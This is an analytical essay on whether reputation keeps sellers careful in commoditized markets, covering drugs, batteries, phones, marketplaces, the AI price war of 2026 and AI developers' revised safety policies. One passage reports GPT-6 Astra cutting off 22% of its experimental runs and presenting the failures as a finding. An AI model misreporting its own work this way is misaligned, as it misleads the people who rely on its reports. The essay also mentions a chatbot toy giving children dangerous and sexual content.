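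In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would also test more drugs itself. It will buy them from pharmacies and wholesalers and post the results on its website, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026). The agency hasn't disclosed how many drugs it will test, how often, or what consequences manufacturers will face, beyond publication, if their drugs fail. In December NCPA, an association of independent pharmacists, asked whether the program covers prescription drugs or only those sold without one, and how much notice pharmacies and wholesalers will get (*Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program*, 2026).

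Test results would help buyers more directly than ratings of management, because a well-run factory can still produce a bad batch. But tests detect only the contaminants chemists look for, and before 2018 chemists weren't testing valsartan for NDMA.

### Which conditions made reputation fail

Reputation failed at Merck even though its margins were not thin, and most generic makers sell sound drugs despite thin margins. At Merck, Ranbaxy and Huahai, patients could not trace the fault to the drug. All three companies lost a great deal once the faults became public, but that took four to eight years, long enough for Ranbaxy's owners to sell their stake.

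Results for older generics suggest that low prices make hidden faults more likely. The way generics are sold adds two more problems. The company that caused a fault may not be the one named on the bottle, so it is blamed late or not at all. The organizations that choose between suppliers bear little of the harm, so they have little reason to look for faults even when they could afford the tests.

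Some buyers do have a reason to care about quality. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that also runs the hospitals where its patients are treated, pays for the consequences of a bad drug as well as for the drug. It has worked with an independent laboratory, Valisure, to test the generics it buys.

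## Consumer technology: does the penalty reach the seller?

A phone fire is obvious, and buyers of consumer electronics often hear about a dangerous product within weeks. Careless electronics makers therefore can't count on buyers' ignorance, which protected careless drugmakers because patients couldn't tell that a pill was too weak. Electronics makers may still escape punishment if the blame falls on a firm that closes, that nobody can find, or that never planned to sell anything else under the same name.

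Two products that went on sale about a year apart had lithium-ion batteries that overheated and burned. One came from the world's largest phone maker, and the other came from many firms that few buyers had heard of.

### One phone maker and many hoverboard sellers

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016. Two weeks later, after some phones caught fire, it offered to replace all 2.5 million it had sold. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and on October 11 Samsung scrapped the model. It put the cost at \$5.3 billion for about 3 million phones, or roughly \$1,800 each, twice what a buyer had paid.

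Samsung recovered about 96% of the Galaxy Note7 phones by January 2017, partly by sending American owners a software update that stopped the phone from charging. About 700 employees tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries to find the cause. One supplier's battery casing was too tight and bent the electrodes at a corner, while the replacement batteries, from another supplier, had welding flaws. Samsung presented these results with outside testing organizations and introduced an eight-point battery check, which includes X-rays, taking sample batteries apart, and simulating two weeks of use in five days. It also promised to share the checks with standards bodies, according to AnandTech's *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* (2017).

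None of this shows that Samsung's reputation made it careful beforehand. It was hurrying to launch before Apple's next iPhone, and it was reportedly the only large phone maker that certified batteries for the US market in its own laboratory. Its shares fell 8% on the day it gave up on the phone, but by late January they were higher than before the recall, largely because its memory-chip business was booming. Samsung's famous name did keep it in the market, and it paid for the damage and changed its tests because it wanted to sell more phones.

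Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled scooters, became a craze in 2015. In July 2016, ten firms recalled about 501,000 of them, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). The largest seller, Swagway, had sold 267,000 and offered repairs or credit towards a safer model. A Miami clothing company had sold 800 under eight different names.

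Hoverboard LLC sold 70,000 boards, one in seven of the hoverboards recalled, many of them from shopping mall kiosks. It promised replacements but has since gone out of business, and CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) now lists no remedy for owners.

The makers of the LayZ Board were even harder to reach. In March 2017 one of their boards started a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that killed two girls. That October the brand was involved in another fire, which destroyed one home and damaged four. More than 3,000 of the boards had entered the country, according to CPSC (2017). A recall needs the maker's cooperation, and the agency's spokeswoman told Consumer Reports that it could not find the manufacturer, so it warned owners instead.

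The boards and the phone may have overheated or caught fire at similar monthly rates. The ten firms' boards produced 99 reports of overheating or fire, about one for every 5,000 sold, while the 1.9 million Note 7s in the United States produced 96, about one for every 20,000. But Americans had the phones for less than two months and many of the boards for more than six. The products differed more clearly in what happened to their owners afterwards.

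### Retailers moved before the regulator had a standard

Amazon, Overstock and other retailers stopped selling hoverboards as reports of fires mounted during the 2015 holiday season, according to Retail Dive. In January 2016 Amazon offered a full refund to everyone who had bought one from it. Kaye praised Amazon, urged other sellers to do the same, and said that no safety standard for hoverboards existed yet (*Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, 2016). Some boards carried the mark of UL, a private organization that tests products for safety, but UL had certified only components such as battery packs, so Kaye called the mark misleading at best and possibly counterfeit.

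UL soon wrote a standard for the hoverboard's whole electrical system, UL 2272. On February 18, 2016, the head of the CPSC's compliance office urged every maker, importer and retailer to follow it (Howell 2016). The standard was voluntary, but the CPSC could treat a board that failed it as a serious hazard, and later threatened to seize such boards at the border. At the CPSC's request, the Chinese company Alibaba required certificates from hoverboard sellers on its two online marketplaces.

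By late 2017, 78 companies had certified products, and no recalled board was among them, according to Consumer Reports. But many of the recalled boards went on sale before UL had a standard to certify them against, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence comes from a letter by Robert Kaye (2018), Howell's successor. From December 2015 to early February 2018, the CPSC received 283 reports of hoverboards burning or overheating, overwhelmingly from boards that didn't meet the standard. Comparing the incident rates of compliant and noncompliant boards would require sales figures for each.

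The retailers could act quickly because each had a reputation to protect and controlled the sale. The standard then gave them something specific to ask for and let firms that buyers had never heard of prove they were careful.

### E-bike batteries in New York City

Delivery workers in New York bought electric bicycles and scooters in large numbers during the pandemic, many with cheap batteries that no laboratory had certified. The counts below combine fire department reports with figures from City of New York (2023); the local news site THE CITY; Khalifeh (2026), in *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze*; and Hanssen, Webb and Shwe (2026), in *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse*.

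| Year | Battery fires | Fires in buildings | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | – | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | – | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | – | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | – | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 144 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 149 by mid-November | 1 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 423 | 161 | 9 |

The count of nine deaths in 2026 appears to exclude a fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, that killed six people on November 5. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there, but investigators had not yet confirmed the cause.

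Since September 16, 2023, sellers in New York City have needed certification from an accredited laboratory for e-bikes, scooters and their batteries. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 39* (2023) set a penalty of zero dollars for a first violation and up to \$1,000 for later ones. In 2024 the council raised the maximum to \$2,000 for each type of device and let the city padlock shops that kept breaking the law. One legislator pointed to HQ E-Bike Repair, a shop that stayed open after officials cited it for violations and then had a fire that killed four people.

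Deaths fell from 18 to 6 and then to 1, and the fire department credited its inspections and public education. But deaths are a poor measure because a single fire can kill several people, as when a Bronx fire killed a mother and three teenagers in October 2026. The number of building fires is a steadier measure. It fell by about a fifth in 2024, but at the 2026 pace it will reach around 180 by the end of the year, the same level as in 2023. The city may well have more e-bikes now, so each may be safer, but the law has not yet made homes safer overall.

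Most of the increase in 2026 came from fires outside buildings, including 87 in garbage trucks by early October. Experts interviewed in *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) blamed batteries that are wearing out and owners who throw them in the trash. Daniel Flynn, the fire department's second-in-command, also attributed part of the rise to better reporting.

The law regulates sales, so it does nothing about uncertified batteries that people already own. The city ran a trade-in program in 2025 and then dropped it, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026). Komanoff argues in *GET OUT* (2026) that the city should confiscate dangerous batteries and pay for it with a surcharge.

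Shops also keep breaking the law. In the law's first year, the city's consumer agency issued over 275 violations to local shops in about 650 inspections, according to City of New York's *Mayor Adams, Speaker Adams Announce New Enforcement Powers* (2024). In August and September 2026, it issued more than 130 violations in just over 200 inspections. Inspectors may have become better at choosing which shops to visit, and one shop can receive several violations, but three years of enforcement hasn't made uncertified batteries rare. A small shop has little reputation to lose, and neighbors killed in a fire were often not its customers.

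### Phones that miss their security updates

A phone without its latest security updates looks and works like any other, so the fault is as hard to notice as a weak pill. Google writes most of Android, the software on most of the world's smartphones, and publishes security fixes every month. Each phone maker then has to adapt the fixes to its own models, which costs money and brings in nothing from customers who have already paid.

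In 2015 Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of the University of Cambridge analyzed data from 20,400 Android devices. On average, 87.7% of them were exposed to at least one of 11 publicly known critical flaws. The researchers blamed this partly on a market in which makers knew how well they would support a phone but buyers did not.

Some makers also misled their customers. In 2018 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of Security Research Labs, a German firm, checked the software of 1,200 phones for every fix released in 2017. Many phones displayed a recent update date but lacked fixes due by that date. Phones from Google, Sony and Samsung missed at most one fix on average, and those from the Chinese makers TCL and ZTE missed more than four. Phones with chips from MediaTek, common in cheap models, missed nearly ten. If the flaw is in a chip, the phone maker may have to wait for the chip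 maker's fix, so a missing fix isn't always the phone maker's fault.

Google could press phone makers to deliver security fixes because they need its license to include its app store. The Verge reported in October 2018 that Google's contracts now required at least four security updates in a phone's first year and further updates in its second, and that Google could refuse to approve future phones from makers that failed to comply. Security Research Labs later found that the average number of missing fixes had roughly halved between 2018 and 2019, though its own publicity may also have helped. The rule covered only models that more than 100,000 people had activated, so it left out the most obscure phones, whose makers have the least reputation to protect.

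The European Union went further. Since June 2025, its rules on phone design have required makers to keep free updates available for at least five years after they stop selling a model. The text applies to makers "if they provide" updates, so a company that issued none might argue that it had complied. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will close much of that gap from December 2027, when makers of connected products will have to fix security flaws for at least five years in most cases or face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales.

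Competition also lengthened support. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 phone in 2023, and Samsung matched it for its best phones three months later. In 2024 Samsung promised six years for a phone that cost about \$200. A cheap phone can therefore come with long support when its seller also sells expensive phones.

### Amazon and the duty to recall

Google, Alibaba and the hoverboard retailers all acted as gatekeepers, firms that other sellers need to reach buyers. A gatekeeper with a valuable brand can impose standards on sellers without one. It often has reason to, because buyers who can't find the maker will blame the gatekeeper, and a scandal could hurt sales of its thousands of other products.

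Amazon's conduct shows the limits of that reason. It stopped selling hoverboards in December 2015 and emailed buyers, but the email did not mention fires. The next month, a Tennessee buyer's house burned down. She sued Amazon because the marketplace seller was out of reach. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was not the seller under Tennessee law, but that a jury could decide whether its warning was adequate.

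In July 2021 the CPSC brought a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 products, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, hair dryers without protection against electric shock, and children's sleepwear that could catch fire too easily. Other companies had sold them through a program in which Amazon stores the goods, ships them and handles returns. Amazon had already removed the products, written to buyers and given them credit. The CPSC thought this fell short of a proper recall, and in July 2024 it ruled unanimously that Amazon was legally a distributor of these goods and had to recall them. In its final order, in January 2025, the CPSC required Amazon to notify buyers and the public and to refund buyers who proved they had disposed of the product.

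Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order. It argued that it had only stored and transported the goods, like a delivery company, and that the CPSC's structure was unconstitutional because the same commissioners acted as prosecutor and judge. Two months later President Trump removed three of the agency's five commissioners, which weakened the body that enforces such orders.

Amazon was willing to issue refunds but fought a legal duty to do so. This is reasonable from its point of view, since a legal duty covers every future product, while a voluntary refund costs it one payment. It has accepted some responsibility by contract. Since 2021 it has paid many buyers' claims of up to \$1,000 for injury or damage, and it requires its larger sellers to carry liability insurance, which partly makes up for some sellers having too few assets to pay claims. The EU prefers to regulate marketplaces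 directly. Since December 2024 they have had to remove a dangerous product within two working days of an official order, and most consumer products need a responsible company based in the EU, so that officials always have someone to contact.

### The teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's model

FoloToy, a small company in Singapore, sold Kumma, a \$99 talking teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. In longer conversations, Kumma told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail.

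OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access within days for breaking its rules on protecting minors, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys while it checked them. Both probably acted faster than a regulator would have. But Kumma was back on sale within about two weeks, after what FoloToy described as a week of review and testing, and its website reportedly offered newer OpenAI models. In December PIRG found that another toy, a rabbit made by Alilo, also talked about sexual topics. Alilo advertised that the rabbit used an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told reporters that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and was investigating whether the company was using its service. The following month, a California state senator proposed a four-year ban on toys with built-in chatbots.

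OpenAI was better placed than Amazon to notice the problem, because Kumma's conversations ran through its own computers. It still acted only after outsiders had tested the bear and named OpenAI in the results. Without PIRG, parents would probably have blamed FoloToy, if they blamed anyone.

### When a gatekeeper can replace a seller's reputation

In the earlier example from Shapiro's model, at a price of 10.50, a firm stayed careful only if at least four in ten of its lapses were caught. If buyers notice only one in ten, a marketplace acting as gatekeeper has to catch a third of the lapses they miss, which is demanding but possible.

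A marketplace ban works only if the expelled seller stays out. A firm that can reopen the next day under another name, as the Miami clothing company with eight names could have done, loses almost nothing when it is banned. Testing goods after they go on sale won't deter such a firm, so the marketplace has to check before the first sale, as Alibaba did by asking for certificates. Some careful small makers won't be able to afford these checks.

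The seller must also have no easy way around the gatekeeper. Google's rules work because few people outside China want an Android phone without Google's app store. A New York delivery worker can buy a battery from a corner shop, a foreign website or another rider, and none of those sellers loses much if the battery catches fire. Delivery apps are well known and decide who may work through them, so they could require certified batteries, but if only one app did, its couriers might just switch to another.

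Rival gatekeepers can undercut each other just as rival sellers can, which is a reason for a minimum standard that binds them all. New York's fire officials have lobbied Congress for such a standard for batteries. It would stop uncertified batteries at the border, before any shop or website could sell them, but as of November 2026 the officials were still waiting for it.

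## How far frontier AI has become a commodity

The relevance of airlines, generic drugs and e-bike batteries to AI depends partly on whether AI models have become near-substitutes sold at thin margins. In 2026, prices fell extremely fast and new sellers kept arriving, but models have become much more alike for routine work than for the hardest tasks.

### The price war

AI developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). In June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes. On July 30 it cut the price of Luna, the smallest, by 80% and the price of Terra, the mid-sized model, by 20%, but left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Developers often wait months after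 a launch to cut prices. OpenAI waited three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, but rivals' prices probably influenced its size. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have compared unfavorably with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

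On August 10, Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the price of its mid-priced model, Sonnet 5, which it had launched a month earlier at a temporary discount. OpenAI then discounted its Sol model, and on September 22 the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before, advertising its low price, and the new models removed much of that advantage, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

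The list prices below are per million input and output tokens. They come from Woolf's timeline, except those for the newest Fable model, which come from Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Line of models | June or July 2026 | Latest price, by November | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (OpenAI's cheapest) | \$1 / \$6 | \$0.10 / \$0.50 | 92% |
| Sol (OpenAI's main model) | \$5 / \$30 | \$2 / \$10 | 67% |
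| Opus (Anthropic's main model) | \$5 / \$25 | \$4 / \$20 | 20% |
| Fable (Anthropic's strongest public model) | \$10 / \$50 | \$8 / \$40 | 20% |

The cheapest model had the largest price cut, and the most expensive had one of the smallest. Luna's price is now close to what DeepSeek charged in April for its small V4 Flash model, \$0.14 for input and \$0.28 for output.

List prices leave out a discount that matters a great deal for AI agents, which reread the whole conversation at every step. Developers charge much less for text the model has already processed, and Anthropic cut this price by 75% for Fable in September. Woolf estimated that users' bills would fall almost as much, but that holds only if rereading makes up nearly the whole bill. If 97% of tokens are reread, 2% are new input and 1% are output, then the bill falls by about 44%.

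The price of a fixed level of ability fell faster than any single product's price. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 at \$50 per million output tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis later scored it at 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. Three weeks after that release, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58, cost \$20. On October 23 the Chinese company Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55, for \$10, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported. The price of that level of ability had fallen by 80% in 52 days. (Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the fall in the cost of a finished task may have been larger or smaller.)

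OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier for roughly 6% of the cost per task. OpenAI chose that comparison, but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the equivalent price did for any earlier transformative technology.

### What happened to margins

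Low prices don't necessarily mean thin margins, because costs have fallen too. OpenAI says that its own model rewrote some of the software that runs GPT-5.6, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. It says the model also ran experiments that made GPT-5.6 over 15% more efficient at producing tokens. If those savings multiply, they come to about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% price cut came from other improvements, for which OpenAI gives no figures, or from a lower margin. Anthropic cut its prices less and says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to run than Opus 5, so its margins may have changed little.

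Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, thinks the price war is reducing what both companies can earn. He told Nolan (2026, *What AI slowdown?*) that optimistic investors expect better models to sell for higher prices, but that most technologies have not developed that way.

So far, lower prices have come with higher spending. Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many AI models, found that the average cost of a token by October was 43% of its April level, yet its customers' total spending had risen, so they must have been using at least 2.3 times as many tokens. That growth can make up for a developer's thinner margin on each token, as long as the margin does not vanish.

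### How alike the models are

If anyone can download a model as good as the one a company sells, the company can't charge much more than the cost of running it. The delay before such a model appears therefore gives a rough idea of how long the company can charge a premium.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model (one that only its developer controls) had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

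These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. In Raschka's data, the gap at release has not steadily narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely for more than two years without catching up. The true gap may be larger, since developers of closed models have stronger ones they haven't released.

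Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index, found an average gap of four months in 2026. It described this as roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider for hacking and cyber defense. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models. Because these groups used different tests, their results don't show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

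The leading closed models score closer to each other than to the open-weight ones. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index in late October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied just behind them.

These overall scores hide differences between models on specific kinds of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology but did badly at software engineering. A law firm and a software company may therefore have good reasons to pay for different models.

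### New sellers, and who uses them

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released models in 2026 that came close to the best American ones at lower prices. Xiaomi, which made the car in the Anhui crash, now has a model near the top of Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Meta, which used to give away its best models, now competes with a paid one, Muse Wonder. Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1.

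Customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, have moved quickly to the cheaper ones. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in the month to August 2026 were Chinese. By late September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked first, after its use rose 172% in a week.

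OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, because it attracts people looking for open-weight models, while many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy directly from them. Shares of tokens also differ from shares of spending. Liu reports that Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task, and American models led in most of the others.

American companies have been adopting Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told Liu that GLM-5.2, which he runs on his own server, matches Anthropic's Claude for about 70% of his daily work. But a video creator in Chengdu uses a VPN and pays an intermediary to get Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, because he finds it better at complex coding. When Anthropic blocked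 his account again, he switched to OpenAI's coding tool instead of a Chinese one.

Many users can switch models with little effort. Woolf notes that some coding tools let a programmer try another model by changing one setting, and finds the models hard to tell apart except by feel. This barrier is far lower than the one in Tsoy's model, where safety survives a price war between developers only if changing developers is costly. A bank that has spent months testing one model for its customer service may find switching much harder.

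### The case that the frontier is not a commodity

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was above \$65 billion by August 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, up from about \$9 billion at the end of 2025. A company whose product was becoming a commodity could grow this fast in an expanding market, but probably not while charging several times as much as its rivals.

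Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, costs four times as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro and 80 times as much as OpenAI's latest Luna. It scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, ten points above Kimi. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis paid an average of \$26.54 per task to test the model, and that each task took about 45 minutes. O'Shei concluded that the model suits overnight work, such as checking software or searching legal documents, better than work that needs a quick reply.

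The premium seems to come from a limited set of tasks. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but doesn't find it noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Kan and colleagues say its price is already unjustified for many tasks. The newsletter Interconnects describes a cycle in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open-weight models later make the same tasks cheap. It counts about four serious sellers of closed models and many more of open-weight ones. This is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023, although they also considered a single dominant producer possible.

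Models that score about the same on benchmarks can also perform differently on real work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment, and graded the results by hand against what it would expect of an employee. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When Epoch AI tested their successors in November, GPT-6.2 Astra again scored 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task.

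This evidence comes from one employer and about a dozen tasks, and the October tie shows how quickly the result can change. If the difference is real, it supports a higher price only where buyers notice it. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit that stopped 22% of its experimental runs from returning an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A busy customer could easily have believed that finding. Buyers who rely on benchmark scores may think the two products are equal and choose the cheaper one.

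### Where a premium can survive

Routine work, such as sorting customer messages or making simple changes to code, is now close to a commodity. Many models do it well enough, and competition has pushed the price to a small fraction of what it was a year ago. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of this repetitive work. Hosting companies that run the same open-weight model sell a nearly perfect commodity, because their output is identical and they can compete only on price, speed and service.

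AI for the hardest work is not a commodity yet. Only a few companies can supply it, their models have different strengths, and customers pay many times more for it. In Tsoy's formula, if twenty hosts sell one identical model, each earns a margin equal to about 5% of the most any buyer would pay above cost. Four developers whose models are only half as interchangeable ($\gamma = 0.5$) would each earn about 29%. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference between the two parts of the market is probably large.

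The premium at the top is also less secure than in Shapiro's model, where a careful firm keeps its premium indefinitely. However careful an AI developer has been, it can lose its premium within about three months because a rival catches up. This raises the premium needed to keep the developer careful, as a higher interest rate does in Shapiro's formula, though fast growth lowers the premium needed.

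The same companies often sell in both parts of the market. If Luna caused a scandal, OpenAI could lose customers who pay for Astra, so it has some reason to be careful with Luna even though Luna earns very little per token. Samsung has a similar reason to be careful with its cheapest phones. A company that only hosts other developers' open-weight models has no premium product to protect.

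## What AI developers have done about safety as competition grew

AI developers began to loosen their safety promises well before the price war. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which in September 2023 published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules that was the first policy of its kind. If a model became able to do something very dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic would pause development or release until it had stronger safeguards. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

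### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave up the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards that the company will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes its existing filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The old policy required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by hostile governments once the models became capable enough, but the new one only recommends this.

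Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think the new duties partly made up for it. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they prefer an open admission to a promise the company would probably have broken.

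An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a very capable model. Either it has a significant lead, or it has strong evidence that every close competitor has its risks under control, in which case it will match them. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival is careless. Commoditization therefore weakens what remains of the pledge, because a company whose rivals have caught up has no lead, and each new rival makes it less likely that all of them are careful. If each rival independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, three would all meet it 73% of the time, but ten would do so only 35% of the time. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept this appendix.

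Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). One was that the pledge had begun to distort how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company found that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have had to stop or slow down, with serious consequences for the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not. He doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call. Merck faced a similar temptation with Vioxx, because admitting a danger would have been more expensive than staying silent.

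Karnofsky also thought that nobody could meet the next set of requirements in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and protecting a model from a determined government might have meant pausing for longer than that. An achievable target had worked much better, and he credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

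He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to achieve little, because the company couldn't prove that its models were dangerous. In May 2025 it had adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from weapon makers was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Without clear evidence either way, he thought the public would treat a pause as a false alarm, and some companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity.

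Anthropic's policy describes competition among AI developers as a race to the bottom, a kind of collective action problem. Karnofsky does not think the comparison fits, because some rivals would race even if everyone else stopped. If he is right, promises that depend on what rivals do can't restrain those companies, and only an outside authority could.

In its own explanations, Anthropic put more weight on competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its formal announcement, Anthropic (2026)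 cited uncertainty about dangerous capabilities, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In comments on Karnofsky's post, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another objected that nobody was discussing Karnofsky's financial interest (his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president). Karnofsky replied that he had always written about escape clauses, and the old policy did contain one. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The rewrite therefore replaced strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax with weaker ones that it may tighten.

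The damage to trust may extend beyond Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now regard every developer's safety promises as worthless. Customers don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the reduction, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

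Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with such policies took competitors' models into account:

| Company | How a rival's model could matter, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to act |
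| OpenAI | It might lower its requirements, under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached its highest risk level only if that particular model made a disaster possible |
| Microsoft | It compared a model's dangerous abilities with those of existing tools, including open-weight models |
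| Amazon | It asked whether a model helped more than public research and tools did, which might include other models |

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse, because a refusal prevents little harm if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model. The reasoning fails for accidents, because a chatbot that gives bad advice to people in distress harms more of them as it gains users, however many careless rivals it has. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

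Companies may also misjudge their rivals. A developer can rarely verify what a competitor's model can do or what protections it has, and it saves money by assuming those protections are weak. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could lead many others to relax their standards at once, or that standards could slip in steps too small to notice. Ten successive increases of 3%, for example, raise a risk by 34%. They doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

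In a commoditized market, the conditions for using these clauses would often be met. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about three months, and users can remove the open models' safeguards. A developer may therefore be able, most of the time, to invoke a clause that refers to the least careful capable rival.

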